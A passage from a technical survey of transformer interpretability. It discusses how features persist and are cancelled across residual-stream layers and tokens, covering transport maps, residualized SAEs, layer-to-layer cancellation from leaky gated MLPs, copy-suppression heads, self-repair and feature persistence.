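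A more flexible test doesn't require the feature to keep its direction. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the stream at one layer to the stream $k$ layers later at the same token position:

$$\hat{x}_{l+k,t} = T x_{l,t} + b$$

For an SAE feature at the later layer with decoder direction $d$, the predicted strength is $d \cdot \hat{x}_{l+k,t}$ and the true strength is $d \cdot x_{l+k,t}$. The $R^2$ score between them measures the share of the variation in the feature's true strength that the map predicts.

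In Gemma 2 2B, many features at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. $R^2$ fell over longer distances, and it was generally lower for features at layer 20, even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers delete old information to make room for new features.

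The maps preserved most of what the model needed. The researchers replaced the stream at 5 of 256 positions with the map's prediction and recorded the increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. For maps spanning fewer than five layers, the increase was below 1.2% of that caused by setting the same streams to zero. For maps spanning ten layers, it was 7.1%.

They also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in linear transport:

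$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

Each $\rho_i$ is a canonical correlation, which measures how well the earlier layer predicts one direction of the later layer. For layer 10, the estimate was 2,198 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions over one layer, 1,453 over seven and 1,291 over ten. But the formula measures how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not its strength, so it would still give 2,304 if every $\rho_i^2$ were only 0.1.

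A high $R^2$ shows that the earlier stream contained enough information to predict the feature linearly, though the feature may not have existed yet. A later layer could build it from several earlier features, and a linear map could learn the same combination.

A low $R^2$ is also ambiguous. Szablewski and Masiak interpret it as a sign that later layers computed the feature nonlinearly, but attention could have brought the information from another position, and their maps don't take other positions as input. $R^2$ could even be low when the original write remains intact, if later components add to the same direction.

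### Residualized SAEs

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use the same kind of map to separate old information from new. They first fit a map from an earlier layer to a later one, then train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder:

$$r_{l+k,t} = x_{l+k,t} - \left(A x_{l,t} + c\right)$$

The rebuilt full stream is the sum of the SAE's output and the map's prediction from the rebuilt earlier layer. The SAE therefore does not need dictionary entries for information the map already supplies.

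In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, the maps alone explained a large share of the variation in later layers, though in Gemma this share fell as the distance between layers grew. Residualized SAEs also learned fewer near-duplicate directions than ordinary SAEs. Both results suggest that an ordinary SAE uses part of its dictionary to represent information carried over from earlier layers.

Residualized SAEs reconstructed the stream less accurately overall than ordinary SAEs, but their reconstructions often preserved the model's predictions better. In Pythia, they captured 78–86% of the variation in the stream, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. When the researchers replaced the stream with reconstructions at several layers of Gemma in a single run, the model's loss rose by 0.74–1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia, residualized SAEs did better in this kind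 of test only when 160 or more features could be active at each layer.

Residualized SAEs usually did worse than ordinary ones when tested on removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the useful signal. With 160 active features in Pythia, ordinary SAEs scored 0.035 and residualized ones −0.022 when the researchers removed the same total number of features. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing several residualized features together can also remove information the classifier needs.

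### Individual entries of the stream

Fernando and Guitchounts followed single entries of the residual stream, which they call units, through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the units at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia extracts, before every attention and MLP sublayer, giving 64 successive states. For most units, the correlation between neighbouring states was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Attention changed the units less than the MLPs did.

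They find this surprising because the stream has no privileged basis. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that one could rotate the axes of the whole stream and adjust the weights to get a model that behaves identically, so single units need not mean anything. But the stream is a running sum, so it has some continuity from layer to layer whichever axes one chooses.

The measured correlations also allow for a lot of change. If an update is independent of a unit's current value, a correlation of 0.8 means the update's standard deviation is 75% of the unit's. After ten such updates, the correlation with the starting value would be only $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$.

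Mutual information between neighbouring states, which also captures nonlinear relationships, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that simpler, linear relationships replace complex ones. The drop could also be a measurement error. Their published formula adds up probability densities without accounting for the spacing between the points, which would make the estimate fall as activations spread out.

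They also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change over the layers. The units traced 10.7 loops on average, compared with roughly zero when the layers were shuffled. So although units change little from one state to the next, their values can swing back and forth across the network.

### The "carry-through" experiments

The tests so far track what happens to features that a model represents. A series of experiments on small transformers (at most 13 million parameters) tested whether information reaches the late layers even when the model has no use for it.

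In one experiment, a six-layer model learned to predict paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the experimenter had predicted that late positions would hold little information about the starting cell. But a probe for the starting cell scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on an untrained one, a larger gap than the 0.10 the prediction allowed.

The experimenter then proposed "carry-through", the idea that attention copies distinctive early tokens forward whether or not they are useful. The experimenter correctly predicted from this that a model trained on web server logs would retain the size of the first request in a session. But the model also represented a running count of large responses. The experimenter had expected this count to be absent because the model would have to compute it. The gap for the count was 0.22 even after controlling for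 token position.

Carry-through involves movement between positions as well as layers, so these results don't show that one residual stream preserved a feature across layers. They fit better with Rofin and colleagues' finding that pre-caching and shared weights can produce features that aren't needed for the next prediction.

### From the current token to the next

Each residual stream begins as the embedding of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Therefore, at some depth, information about the prediction has to outweigh information about the current token's identity.

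*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) located this change with the logit lens. Gemma-2-2B uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions, so the lens can detect both the current token and the predicted next token. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the stream mostly matched the current token in the early layers and the next token in the late ones, and the change came at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at different depths.

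The timing also varies between tokens. In the phrase "musical chord into", the stream at "chord" stopped reading as "chord" after layer 10 and read as "into" from layer 18. The stream at "musical" still read as "musical" at layer 20.

If the old token's identity gets in the way of the prediction, weakening the residual connection should help. Lys and colleagues tried this in 12-layer models by multiplying the old stream by a factor $\alpha$ before adding a layer's output:

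$$x_{l+1,t} = \alpha x_{l,t} + F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l,t})\big)$$

Weakening the connection at one layer at a time gave a consistent improvement only at the first layer. A model trained to learn where to weaken it did so at the last layer, and its scores on four benchmarks rose by 0.3–0.8 points. These gains are small, and the shift in the larger models occurred at neither layer, so the results are weak evidence that the old token causes much interference.

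The two kinds of information can also coexist. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the lenses already ranked the model's final prediction first at a fifth to a third of positions, while the logit lens almost never did in the early layers. Some of this success may come from guessing based on the current token alone, since "in front" is usually followed by "of" regardless of the wider context.

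The directions the lenses read changed most in roughly the first and last fifths of the network and stayed fairly stable in between. Throughout, each layer's contribution was nearly at right angles to the existing residual stream, so layers generally added new content without erasing the old. In the last phase, the contributions grew up to ten times longer. The prediction can therefore dominate the stream while much of the earlier content remains in the sum, although a layer may write in the opposite direction to what the previous layer wrote.

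## How later components cancel what earlier ones wrote

A layer's contribution can be nearly orthogonal to the whole residual stream and still oppose what the previous layer wrote. Suppose the stream has length 50 and includes a vector of length 10 from the previous layer. The next layer writes a vector of length 10, with a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the previous layer's write and 0 to the rest of the stream. Its cosine similarity with the whole stream is only −0.04. Researchers therefore have to compare the layers' writes with each other to detect cancellation.

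Patrawala, Feng and colleagues made this comparison for seven families of open models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), first presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

### Adjacent layers write against each other

Write $c_{i,t} = a_{i,t} + m_{i,t}$ for the contribution of layer $i$ at token $t$. For every pair of layers, Patrawala and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity of their contributions:

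$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{c_{i,t} \cdot c_{j,t}}{\lVert c_{i,t} \rVert\, \lVert c_{j,t} \rVert}$$

The average covered about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was already there, the entries of $M$ should be zero or positive. But in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the reported average for adjacent layers was about −0.2. Most values lay between −0.3 and −0.15, and the lowest were near −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

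Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. In GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, even neighbouring layers didn't consistently oppose each other. Patrawala and colleagues call the effect the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism (TLCM).

The cosine alone does not determine how much of a write disappears, because the lengths of the two vectors also matter:

$$\text{fraction removed} = -\cos(c_i, c_{i+1}) \, \frac{\lVert c_{i+1} \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

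If an earlier and a later layer each write a vector of length 10, and the cosine between the two is −0.2, the later write cancels 20% of the earlier one, reducing it from 10 to 8 along its original direction. The rest of the later write has length 9.8 and is at right angles to the earlier one, so most of the later write adds something new. A cosine of −0.4 would cancel 40%, as would a cosine of −0.2 if the later write were twice as long. These figures apply to the earlier write as a whole, so one feature in it could vanish while another grows.

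The average also mixes two kinds of cases. Across tokens and layer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines had a large peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip around −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues used −0.1 as a cutoff and counted each adjacent pair below it as one correction.

This count varies by token. In 79,000 tokens of text written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the model's 31 adjacent pairs, while the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and brackets also had high counts, and the beginning-of-text marker had no corrections. In long Wikipedia articles, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the tokens with high counts are those whose meaning depends most on context, though they sorted the tokens by inspection and did not measure context dependence.

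The effect develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21%, the effect had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers.

### Constant offsets and shared directions

The average cosine between two layers' outputs can be negative even if neither layer responds to the other. If layer 10 added the same vector at every token and layer 11 always subtracted it, the cosine would be negative at every token, but no information about the text would be lost.

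To check whether a constant offset explains the negative cosines, Patrawala and colleagues compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. A constant offset would appear at both tokens and make the cosines of these mismatched pairs negative too. For layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. So a constant offset can account for only a few percent of the effect in this model, and a cosine of −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mismatched mean.

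The comparison does not rule out a shared direction whose sign varies between tokens. Layer 10 might write +3 along some direction at one token and −3 at another, with layer 11 always writing the opposite. Comparisons between mismatched tokens would then average to zero. A single such direction is unlikely to explain all of the cancellation, because capturing 80% of the variation in one layer's contributions takes 500 to 800 directions, but the cancellation could be concentrated in a few of them.

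*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) applied stricter controls to more models. The paper left out the first token, subtracted each layer's mean contribution, and zeroed the five entries of the residual stream with the largest contributions. The table gives average cosines for adjacent pairs between about one-eighth and five-eighths of the way through each model.

| Model | Raw cosine | With controls |
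|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.118 | −0.127 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.026 | −0.035 |
| Gemma 2B | −0.015 | −0.145 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.083 | −0.052 |
| GPT-2 | +0.220 | +0.148 |

The cancellation in Llama 3.1 does not come from a constant offset or a few large entries. In Phi-3-mini, a constant offset hid a weak cancellation, and in Gemma 2B, a single large entry hid most of the cancellation. The list of five families out of seven therefore depends partly on how cancellation is measured.

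The reported size of the effect also needs adjusting. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the original study's released code on Llama 3.1 8B, the average over the same range of layers was −0.133 for the base model and −0.123 for the Instruct model. Only the strongest pairs went below −0.2. If the writes had equal norms, a layer in this range would remove about 12–13% of the previous write on average. Over all adjacent pairs in the model, the average was only about −0.03.

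Patrawala and colleagues also considered normalization as a cause of the cancellation. Normalization removes information about the residual stream's magnitude from each sublayer's input, so a sublayer might write too much, and the next layer would then correct the excess. But Gemma 2 also normalizes each sublayer's output, OLMo 2 normalizes after each sublayer instead of before it, and both models still show the cancellation.

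### How the next layer responds

To test whether a layer reacts to the previous layer's write, Patrawala and colleagues changed the input of layer $i+1$ from $x$ to $x + \alpha c_i$, where $c_i$ is the vector layer $i$ wrote. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubled that write, and $\alpha = -1$ removed it. The cosine between $c_i$ and the output of layer $i+1$ fell almost linearly as $\alpha$ rose. Removing the write often made the cosine positive, which means layer $i+1$ wrote part of the missing vector itself. The response weakened once $\alpha$ exceeded about 2.

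So the next layer does depend on what the previous one wrote. However, a layer that opposed every vector in its input would respond in the same way. To find out whether the correction is selective, Patrawala and colleagues took the symmetric part of the layer's Jacobian $J$, here the derivative of its contribution with respect to its input:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J + J^{\top}\right)$$

If $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then a small addition to the stream along $v$ comes out of the layer at $1 + \lambda$ times its original strength. The layer removes the addition completely when $\lambda = -1$, leaves it unchanged when $\lambda = 0$, and increases it by half when $\lambda = 0.5$.

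In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues then selected the fifty eigenvectors that accounted for the most variance in the previous layer's write, a little over 15% in total. Their eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5 in 50 cases with cancellation, and near zero in 50 cases without it. In the cases with cancellation, the layer seems to remove some directions and reinforce others.

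Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would delete the wrong ones. They say they did not test this hypothesis. A test would require identifying the features in a write and checking whether the ones that disappear are those that don't fit the context.

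### Leaky gates

Dam and Gopalakrishnan propose a simpler cause. Most recent models have gated MLPs, which compute

$$m = W_{\text{down}} \big( \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\, z) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, z \big)$$

where $z$ is the normalized input and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron takes two readings of the stream, passes one of them (the gate) through the function $\phi$, and multiplies the results. It then writes its output direction, scaled by that product.

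A common choice for $\phi$ is SiLU, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid. Its output is slightly negative for negative inputs and approaches zero as they become very negative. A gate reading of −1 gives about −0.27, so a neuron whose other reading is 4 writes about −1.1 times its output direction. If the output direction is similar to the direction the neuron reads, the neuron subtracts a little of what it read. Dam and Gopalakrishnan describe such a gate as closed but leaking.

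Each leak is small, but each layer has thousands of neurons. In the ten gated models examined, 62–83% of gates were closed at a typical token, and 53–91% of neurons had output directions that leaned towards their input directions. As a result, when a vector was added to the stream in a random direction, the next MLP removed 15–46% of its length on average. The effect varied widely by direction, and in each model about a fifth to two-fifths of the vectors grew.

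This agrees with the earlier finding that MLPs do most of the cancelling. Patrawala and colleagues observed that MLPs write against the outputs of the previous MLP and the previous attention layer, while attention outputs at different layers tend to reinforce each other.

To measure the leak's role, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's write $v$ from the next MLP's input and compared the outputs. In units of the length of $v$, what the next layer writes along $v$ is

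$$A + C - D$$

$A$ is attention's share. $C$ is what the MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is missing from its input, and $D$, the damping, is how much the presence of $v$ reduces that amount.

| Model | Attention ($A$) | MLP without $v$ ($C$) | Damping ($D$) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
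| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 |

The net figure for Llama 3.1 understates the cancellation. The MLP subtracts 28% of the previous write in response to it, but would have added 15% in the same direction even without that write. GPT-2 also damps the previous write, but its other terms are larger, so its layers reinforce each other overall.

The damping explains why the effect emerges during training. In OLMo-1B, the damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304 between 2 billion and 3 trillion training tokens, while $C$ stayed between 0.12 and 0.18. It also helps explain why cancellation mostly involves neighbouring layers. This had puzzled Patrawala and colleagues, because it leaves only one layer able to use the information. Two layers after a write, the MLP still damps it 90–95% as strongly per unit. But by then the layer in between has often removed part of the write, and attention tends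 to write more in the same direction. Together, these effects bring the average cosine close to zero.

### Is the correction selective?

If a layer damps earlier writes because they are unsuitable, it should damp the current token's previous write more than an unrelated one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by replacing that write with the one the same layer made at another token in the document. All ten gated models damped the substitute slightly more than the token's own previous write. In nine of the ten, the damping of the token's own write was also within 9% of the damping of a random direction.

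Repeating the Jacobian analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of another token's write produced the same two clusters. For the other token's write, 41% of the eigenvalues were below −0.75 and 16% were above +0.25, compared with 37% and 29% for the token's own previous write. The cluster near −1 is therefore not evidence that a layer has detected an error in the previous write, although the larger positive cluster for the token's own write could reflect some selective reinforcement.

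Dam and Gopalakrishnan confirmed that the leak matters by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but was still −0.170 in a copy trained on the same data with the gates unchanged. The same happened in Llama 3.2 1B.

The altered Qwen model also had a higher loss, 2.89 compared with 2.72. This might mean that cancellation is useful, or only that the model had not finished adapting to its new gates. Small models trained from scratch reached about the same loss with and without the leak, but none of them developed cancellation.

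Cancellation can also occur without leaky gates. In Pythia-160M, which has no gates, it comes from active neurons whose output directions oppose their input directions.

These results remove most of the support for propose-and-reject but don't refute it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared whole writes, so a layer could still single out a few features within them. Their results also fit the evidence that many features carry over between layers. If each layer shrinks a feature by roughly the same proportion at every token, a linear map can predict the feature's later strength very well, as Szablewski and Masiak's maps did over short distances.

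### Heads that suppress a repeated word

Some components, such as the erasing heads in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, cancel specific content. The most closely studied case is L10H7, a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head mainly stops the model from repeating words.

Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression happens in three steps:

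1. At "and", earlier layers write a vector that raises the score of "love", a word already in the text.
2. L10H7 forms its query from this prediction. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV map turns the identity of that token into a vector that lowers the score of "love", and the head writes it at "and".

The head reads from an earlier position, but the cancellation takes place at the current one.

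McDougall and colleagues first checked the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most when the head attended to it. For 95.7% of tokens, a query that predicted the token matched that token's key better than any other key.

They then tested the head on ordinary web text, removing everything it did except lowering the scores of words it attended to and the model was already likely to predict. This reduced version kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output, so about a quarter remains unexplained.

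Later work suggests that copy suppression matters less in larger models, at least on one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier heads copy "Mary" from the text, and copy-suppression heads then lower its score. This suppression equalled 25% of the final gap between the two names' scores in Pythia-410M and about 5% in Pythia-12B.

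Gupta and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each layer. In the four smaller models, the preference for "Mary" rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that small models overshoot and need suppression to correct this. Within individual models, the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but nobody has tested the link by manipulating either one.

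In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used the same kind of sentence to study heads that lower the score of the repeated name, "John". Early in training, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying "John", but the head that would later suppress it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that head gave the second "John" 85% of its attention, and the model's preference for the correct name had begun to recover.

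Dahiya and Blondin then put the fully trained head's weights into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered 35% of the improvement the model would make by the end of training, compared with 68% for Pythia-410M and 41% for Pythia-1B. Suppression may develop after copying because copying creates a need for it, but the order could also come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads for their effect on this one task, so the heads may not suppress copying in general the way L10H7 does.

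### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for some of the loss. Cancellation is one reason for this effect, called self-repair. Without the heads that copy "Mary", the suppression heads have less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main copying heads in GPT-2 Small, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

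When the main heads are removed, other heads, called backup heads, start to promote the right name. They are hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by how much removing each one mattered, and this ranking separated eight known backups from the other heads only slightly better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking them by how much more each head mattered once the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

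Backup heads seem to switch on in an emergency, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair is a response that was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and varied the strength $\lambda$ of an internal signal that carried the answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. A later component's contribution to the right answer approximately followed a straight line:

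$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma \lambda$$

A component with $b = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes nothing when the signal is normal and 2 when the signal is missing. A researcher who tested only those two cases would conclude that it had switched on, although it follows the same rule in both.

Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because their weights favoured or suppressed words for true and false, so the share that opposes the signal may be different elsewhere. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

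Damping by leaky gates can also look like self-repair. If a layer's write is missing, the next MLP no longer subtracts part of it, so the MLP's output in that direction increases.

The amount of repair depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed enough copying heads that the preference for "Mary" would have fallen by 0.5 logits if nothing else had changed. It did not fall in Pythia-410M, but it fell by 0.38 in Pythia-12B.

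### Does a feature lower itself or its rivals at later tokens?

Copy suppression is a form of inhibition between tokens, because an earlier "love" leads a head to lower the score of "love" later on. But it acts on a word the model is about to output. Very few studies have directly tested the separate question of whether an active feature, such as one for French or an angry tone, weakens itself or competing features at later tokens.

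The architecture allows a head's OV map to reverse the sign of the French feature or turn it into a vector that lowers the Spanish feature. Liu and Deng point to a less obvious route, in which a feature changes how strongly later positions attend to its token. The feature could then reduce what those positions copy from the token without any component writing an opposing vector.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It found that for 76–91% of SAE features, activity at one token predicted a positive contribution along the same direction at the next. This is the opposite of self-inhibition, but it is only a correlation. The features with negative weights don't necessarily inhibit themselves, since some properties of text rarely occur twice in a row. The method pairs each feature only with itself, so it could not detect effects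 on competing features.

Studies of repetition also suggest that self-inhibition is not strong, since strong self-inhibition would tend to break repetitive loops. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), a model that starts repeating itself tends to continue, and certain neurons become more active with each cycle. However, *Repetition Neurons* (2024) looks specifically for neurons whose average activation is higher after repetition starts, so its search would miss neurons that become less active.

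A direct test would delete one feature at one token, leave the text unchanged, and measure that feature and competing features at later tokens in higher layers. If any of them then became stronger, the original activity must have been suppressing it. The experiment would also need to delete other directions of the same size, to separate inhibition by that feature from the model's general response to a missing vector.

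## How long features stay elevated across tokens

Cancellation happens across layers at a single token position. To find out how long a feature stays elevated across tokens, researchers compare residual streams at the same layer across different positions.

### Lagged correlation

Choose a direction $d$ and a layer $l$, and record the strength $p_t = d \cdot x_{l,t}$ at every token of a text. The lagged correlation compares each value with the one $\tau$ tokens later:

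$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\big\langle (p_t - \bar{p})(p_{t+\tau} - \bar{p}) \big\rangle}{\big\langle (p_t - \bar{p})^2 \big\rangle}$$

The angle brackets are averages over tokens, and $\bar{p}$ is the mean strength. The correlation is 1 at lag zero. At longer lags, it is positive if high values tend to be followed by other high values $\tau$ tokens later, and near zero if there is no such relationship.

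The correlation at lag one depends on the order of the strengths. The strengths 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 have a correlation of 0.71. The same strengths in the order 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 have a correlation of −1.

A direction's timescale is usually the first lag at which the correlation drops below some threshold. If the correlation shrinks by 5% with every token and the threshold is 0.37, the timescale is 20 tokens.

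The measured timescale also depends on which mean is subtracted. Suppose a feature for French has strength about 8 throughout every French document and about 0 everywhere else. If $\bar{p}$ is the mean over all documents, the correlation is close to 1 at every lag. If $\bar{p}$ is each document's own mean, subtracting it leaves only small fluctuations, and the timescale could be a single token. A long timescale can therefore come from any difference between documents when the mean is taken over all of them, but only from slow changes within a document when each document has its own mean.

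### How much of a residual stream its context explains

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, measured whole residual streams instead of single directions. They ran documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The cosine similarity between the residual streams at two positions a fixed number of tokens apart was noticeably different early and late in a text. A single timescale for a direction may therefore be an average over quite different values.

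An artificial version built for comparison gives each lag its average similarity at every position. It illustrates what a pattern that is constant across positions would look like, but doesn't show whether the similarities exceed chance. Cosine similarity also includes any vector that all residual streams share, which an ordinary correlation would subtract.

Their second measurement was the intrinsic dimension of the streams at a given position. They took the streams at position $t$ in many different texts and compared every pair:

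$$\dim(t) = \frac{1}{\big\langle \cos^2\!\big(x_t^{(i)}, x_t^{(j)}\big) \big\rangle_{i \neq j}}$$

If the streams were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the mean squared cosine would be 0.01 and the estimate would be 100. The estimate rose with position in both models, but stayed almost constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the streams within each text, which mixes early positions with late ones. These results fit Cho and colleagues' entropy estimates, but they don't measure how long any particular piece of information lasts.

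The third measurement comes closest to persistence. Lubana and colleagues took the streams at the previous $w$ positions and looked for the weighted sum of them that best matched the current stream. They then calculated what share of the variance these sums captured:

$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{var}(\hat{x}_{t,i})}{\sum_i \mathrm{var}(x_{t,i})}$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the best match, $i$ indexes the vector's entries, and the variances are across texts. With 500 tokens of context, the share was as high as 80%.

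Part of that figure comes from having so many vectors. In general, 500 vectors span 500 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304. A random 500-dimensional subspace would explain 500/2,304 of the variance on average, or about 22%. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, it would explain about 12%.

The comparison is clearer for shorter contexts. The curves Lubana and colleagues fitted to their results imply that 100 tokens of context explain about 55–59% of the variance. A hundred random directions would explain about 4% in Gemma and 2% in Llama.

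Even so, random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Residual streams vary much more in some directions than in others, and streams from an unrelated document would cover many of the same directions. If 200 of Gemma's dimensions held half the variance, with the rest spread evenly across the others, then 500 independent vectors with the same distribution would explain about 43% of the variance, even if they came from different texts. If the 200 dimensions held 80%, the 500 vectors would explain about 74%.

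The paper's charts include baselines for random directions and for the first token. A stricter control would use 500 consecutive streams from another document. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 80% comes from this particular context rather than the general shape of the residual stream.

A high share also doesn't mean that any feature stayed elevated. Suppose the stream at token 10 contains features A and B, and the stream at token 20 contains only B. If the stream at token 400 contains only A, subtracting the stream at token 20 from the stream at token 10 reproduces it exactly. The context then explains 100% of the stream at token 400, even if A was absent from tokens 11 through 399.

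The procedure also chooses the weights after seeing the stream it has to match. As part of a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues trained a separate module that estimates the current stream from earlier ones with a learned attention layer. On its own, this module explained 29% of the variance in Gemma for stories, 33% for code and 40% for web text. The module still uses the current stream to decide which earlier ones to draw on, so its estimate is not a pure forecast.

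Layer depth also seems to matter. In the 2025 version of *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues report that the part predicted from context made up most of the estimate's length in the middle layers, but not at layer 26 of 32 in Llama. They suggest that later layers discard context that doesn't help predict the next token.

### The persistence of individual SAE features

Different features can produce the same correlation between whole streams in two texts, so Luo and colleagues measured features one at a time, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained two types of standard SAE, each with 16,384 features and neither designed to favor features that last across tokens.

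For feature $j$ with decoder direction $d_j$, let $p_{j,t} = d_j \cdot x_t$. The persistence score at lag $\tau$ is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t+\tau} \mid j \text{ active at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t} \mid j \text{ active at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t}\big]}$$

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its overall average when the feature is active. The numerator is how far above average it still is $\tau$ tokens later. Suppose the average is 2, the projection is 10 when the feature is active, and it is 6 sixteen tokens later. Then

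$$R_j(16) = \frac{6 - 2}{10 - 2} = 0.5$$

so half of the increase remains. A score of 1 would mean that all of it remains, and a score of 0 that the projection has returned to its average.

The score uses the projection at the later token, not the SAE's activation. A feature that has become too weak to activate in the SAE still raises the projection, so the score avoids the spurious localization that nostalgebraist described.

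However, other features can also raise the projection. Suppose the text moves from cricket to football, and a general sports feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the cricket feature. At strength 10, the sports feature adds 3 to the cricket projection, which would account for three of the four units that remained in the example above. A high projection therefore shows that something along the direction persists, but it may not be the original feature.

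Luo and colleagues calculated the score at lags from 1 to 512 tokens, in documents of up to 1,024 tokens. They kept only features that were active at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable activations at every lag. These rules favour features that represent general properties of text over those that represent rare details, such as the closing date of a particular contract.

To test whether persistence depends on a continuing document, they also built shuffled texts from ordinary sentences, in which neighbouring sentences always come from different documents. Each sentence is coherent, but the topic and style keep changing.

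The median score was high at lag one and fell much more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. In natural documents it was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens. In shuffled texts it had dropped to about zero well before that. Luo and colleagues fitted a power law to each decline:

$$R(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87–0.92 for shuffled ones. On the fitted curves, the score at lag 64 is 26% of its value at lag one in natural text and 2–3% in shuffled text.

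The shuffled texts also show that features fade once the text changes subject, even though attention heads can still read the earlier sentence that activated them. Either the model has to detect the property again in each new stretch of text, or it stops retrieving information that no longer seems relevant.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether a feature's past activity helps reconstruct the current stream. They added the activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to the SAE's reconstruction, with one learned weight per feature:

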